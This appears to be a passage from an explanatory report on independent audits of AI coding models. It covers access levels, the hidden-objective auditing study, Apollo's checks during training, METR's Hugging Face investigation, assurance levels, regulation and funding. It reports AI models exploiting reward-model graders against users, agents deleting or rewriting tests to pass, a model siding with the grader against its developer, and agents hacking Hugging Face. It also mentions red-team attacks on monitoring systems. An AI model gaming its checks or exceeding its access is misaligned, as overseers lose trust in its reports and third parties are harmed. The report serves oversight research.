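The argument for white-box access is weaker for coding models than for some other systems. White-box attacks dominate research on image models, where an attacker can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes such attacks harder to compute. Casper and colleagues concede that some of the best attacks on language models come from people writing prompts, and participants in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against all 13 models by doing so. Hughes and colleagues had the weights, and their more sophisticated searches found jailbreaks but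 never found the planted trigger.

The evidence for outside-the-box access is stronger. Meeus and colleagues could separate memorised code from ordinary skill only because they had the training data and an earlier copy of the model. Without similar material, nobody can settle why DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for some groups.

### A search for a hidden objective

Anthropic has directly tested the value of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the AI graders developers use in training, even when this made an answer worse for the user.

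The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing the graders' supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested it had learned the general objective.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

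Casper and colleagues would predict this result, but four teams are weak evidence. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, the team with the least access would still have failed a quarter of the time. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. The data was probably more revealing than usual, because the invented documents described the graders' quirks outright. A real developer's data might not describe what the model has learned.

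The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a commercial coding agent wouldn't know. The experiment doesn't measure how often a team would report a problem in a harmless model.

### Looking at the training run

The objective in that experiment resembles a real problem, since an agent may rewrite tests because doing so once earned it a reward. Checking for this requires access to the training run as well as the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, proposed such checks in July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the proposal.

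Apollo expects some bad tendencies to appear partway through training and then become invisible. For example, an early version of a coding agent might openly plan to delete a failing test, and the developer might respond by rewarding reasoning that looks better. The final version may still delete tests without writing down the plan. An auditor who sees only that version would miss the change.

Apollo therefore proposes three levels of access. An assessor would test intermediate versions of the model, then inspect the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Because these figures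 come from a single scenario and from models that Apollo had trained further for the test, they show that such a shift can happen but not how common it is.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked through about 1,300 transcripts, which is more access than outside investigators normally get. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so they could not check OpenAI's own findings on that question. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. This is among the most useful findings about the incident for an auditor of coding agents.

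### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that an audit will leak their models or trade secrets. A competitor could copy a training method, and a criminal with the weights could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Google made a different argument when it lobbied the European Union on the AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

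The worry about leaks has some basis. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and that in May somebody probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have also stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Casper and colleagues write that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

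The proposed safeguards are technical, physical and legal. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let the auditor submit calculations to run on them remotely. Some calculations return enough information to reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes about individual requests. An auditor who needs unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Confidentiality contracts and penalties, which are normal in financial auditing, would cover what the auditor remembers afterwards.

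Auditors also take their own precautions. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

An audit can also leak in the other direction. An auditor who sends test questions to a developer's servers reveals them, and the developer could train on them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google couldn't see. As MINT Research describes it, the test worked as follows:

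1. Both sides approved the code that would run. Each could black out parts containing trade secrets, provided those parts used only permitted functions with no route to the network.
2. The code ran in a secure enclave, a section of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware produced evidence that the approved code was running.
3. Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions entered the enclave.
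4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The trial fell short of this design in places. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would stay closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence from the hardware, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The researchers estimated from earlier measurements that the encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. The larger burden was the time people spent on contracts and code review.

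This approach could protect a coding benchmark from contamination, but the trial tested for harmful text and used a small model that fitted on one graphics processor. A coding agent also needs a repository, tools and programs to run, and each would probably have to work inside the enclave or exchange data with it safely. The trial kept the questions secret but did not give AVERI a deeper view of the model.

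*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a related three-step protocol for cases where the developer won't share weights and the auditor shares its test material only with regulators. It would let customers check that they are using a system that complied.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits with more access cost more, and not every audit needs full access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust.

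| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled testing; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
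| 2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; incident records; interviews with staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
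| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ in how well an auditor could check the claim that an agent never alters a test just to pass it. A level 1 auditor could give the agent impossible tasks and report how often it cheated. A level 2 auditor could also confirm that customers get the same model that was tested, repeat some of the developer's own tests and ask staff what they did about earlier cheating. Only a level 3 auditor would have a good chance of discovering that the developer had concealed a set of bad results.

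In January, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at level 1. They admitted that level 1 wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries, but considered it better than a company assessing itself. They recommended it as the minimum for all leading models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 impossible with existing technology.

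The cost estimates are loose, as Brundage and colleagues stress. They can also be too low for a developer that releases models often, because a new release can invalidate an audit. Four level 1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, at least as much as a level 2 audit. This is a small expense for a leading AI company, but the web shop can't afford it and has to rely on audits that the developer or someone else pays for.

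The framework also leaves out many products that programmers use. It covers companies that develop leading models and keep the weights private. It excludes open models, which need different methods, and companies that use somebody else's model without significantly extending its abilities. But a company whose scaffold adds an important feature, such as tool use, can count as a developer. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company that builds on another's model would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies commissioned audits.

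### Evaluators inside the companies

Since that paper was published, two developers have given outsiders internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions to their reports. It can't veto the reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also notes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

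OpenAI has let outsiders in for shorter and narrower work, such as METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

These arrangements go beyond level 1 in some respects, such as access to staff and internal information. Whether they reach a higher level also depends on what the evaluators check and whether anyone can stop them from checking it. An agreed scope can exclude the most important question, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

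A developer's right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

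METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent removal, because readers know which conclusions depend on METR's word. But they still can't check those conclusions, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

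The access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Narrower engagements are more relevant to the security of coding agents. METR's *Updates* list two attempts, each lasting three weeks, to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. A customer with black-box access couldn't have run either test, because the monitoring protects the developers' internal work.

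### What the rules require

Developers have made most of these arrangements voluntarily. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, companies could meet the pledge by working with evaluators who measure a model's behaviour without judging it against any standard.

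MINT Research reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers that make leading models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which include most coding models, since August 2025. The European Commission's power to fine their developers was due to begin in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to test them and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't make them hire an outside auditor, but it lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. This is a stronger right than any evaluator has under a voluntary contract.

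The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, fills part of the gap. According to MINT Research, AVERI notes that signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The Code has exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The main risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a coding model's hacking ability is relevant, but its tendency to write insecure voucher code isn't listed.

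The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to addressing code. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds advice on AI to an existing framework for secure programming. It recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning and recording where it came from. It doesn't distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, on the assumption that somebody will check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't require an outside audit.

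| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Outside scrutiny | What it asks about coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Nothing specific in the pledge as Anthropic describes it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Independent compliance audits | Nothing specific in the audit duty as reported |
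| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding and the code is voluntary | The Commission can appoint experts; the code calls for independent evaluators | Hacking ability counts as a serious risk |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | None required | Check AI-written code like any other code, and training data for poisoning |

None of these rules sets a limit on how often a model may write insecure code, follow planted instructions or cheat on tests. An auditor who wants to judge a coding model on these points has to choose the criteria and get the developer's consent.

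### Independence and money

An auditor with good access may still be lenient with a company it depends on. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts conflicts of interest, and government agencies enforce it. Brundage and colleagues want similar protections for AI audits, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. At level 3 and above, they think someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit.

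METR has partly achieved this. It relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of leading ones. It also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company could therefore make METR's work much harder by withdrawing this access.

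SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it can't be. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank can't tell the supervisors who work inside it to leave, although Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to such supervisors.

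Gyges is right about the lack of authority. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it sees. But it doesn't show what would happen if METR found something that could stop a profitable release. A legal right of access would help with that problem, and separate offices would help with the social ties.

Even an independent auditor needs a reliable way to measure what it is auditing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready to support them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. This is less of a problem for a coding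 model's ordinary faults, because an auditor can run a security test on a patch without an agreed way to measure the risk of losing control.

Donations may not be enough to fund audits of every major release. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust AI models.

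AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. It took no payment for the double-blind test of Gemini. MINT Research reports two ideas from Brundage for funding audits on a larger scale. Companies could pay into a common fund, or each could pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor. Under the second idea, Anthropic could still pay Accenture for an evaluation, but someone else would have to choose Accenture.
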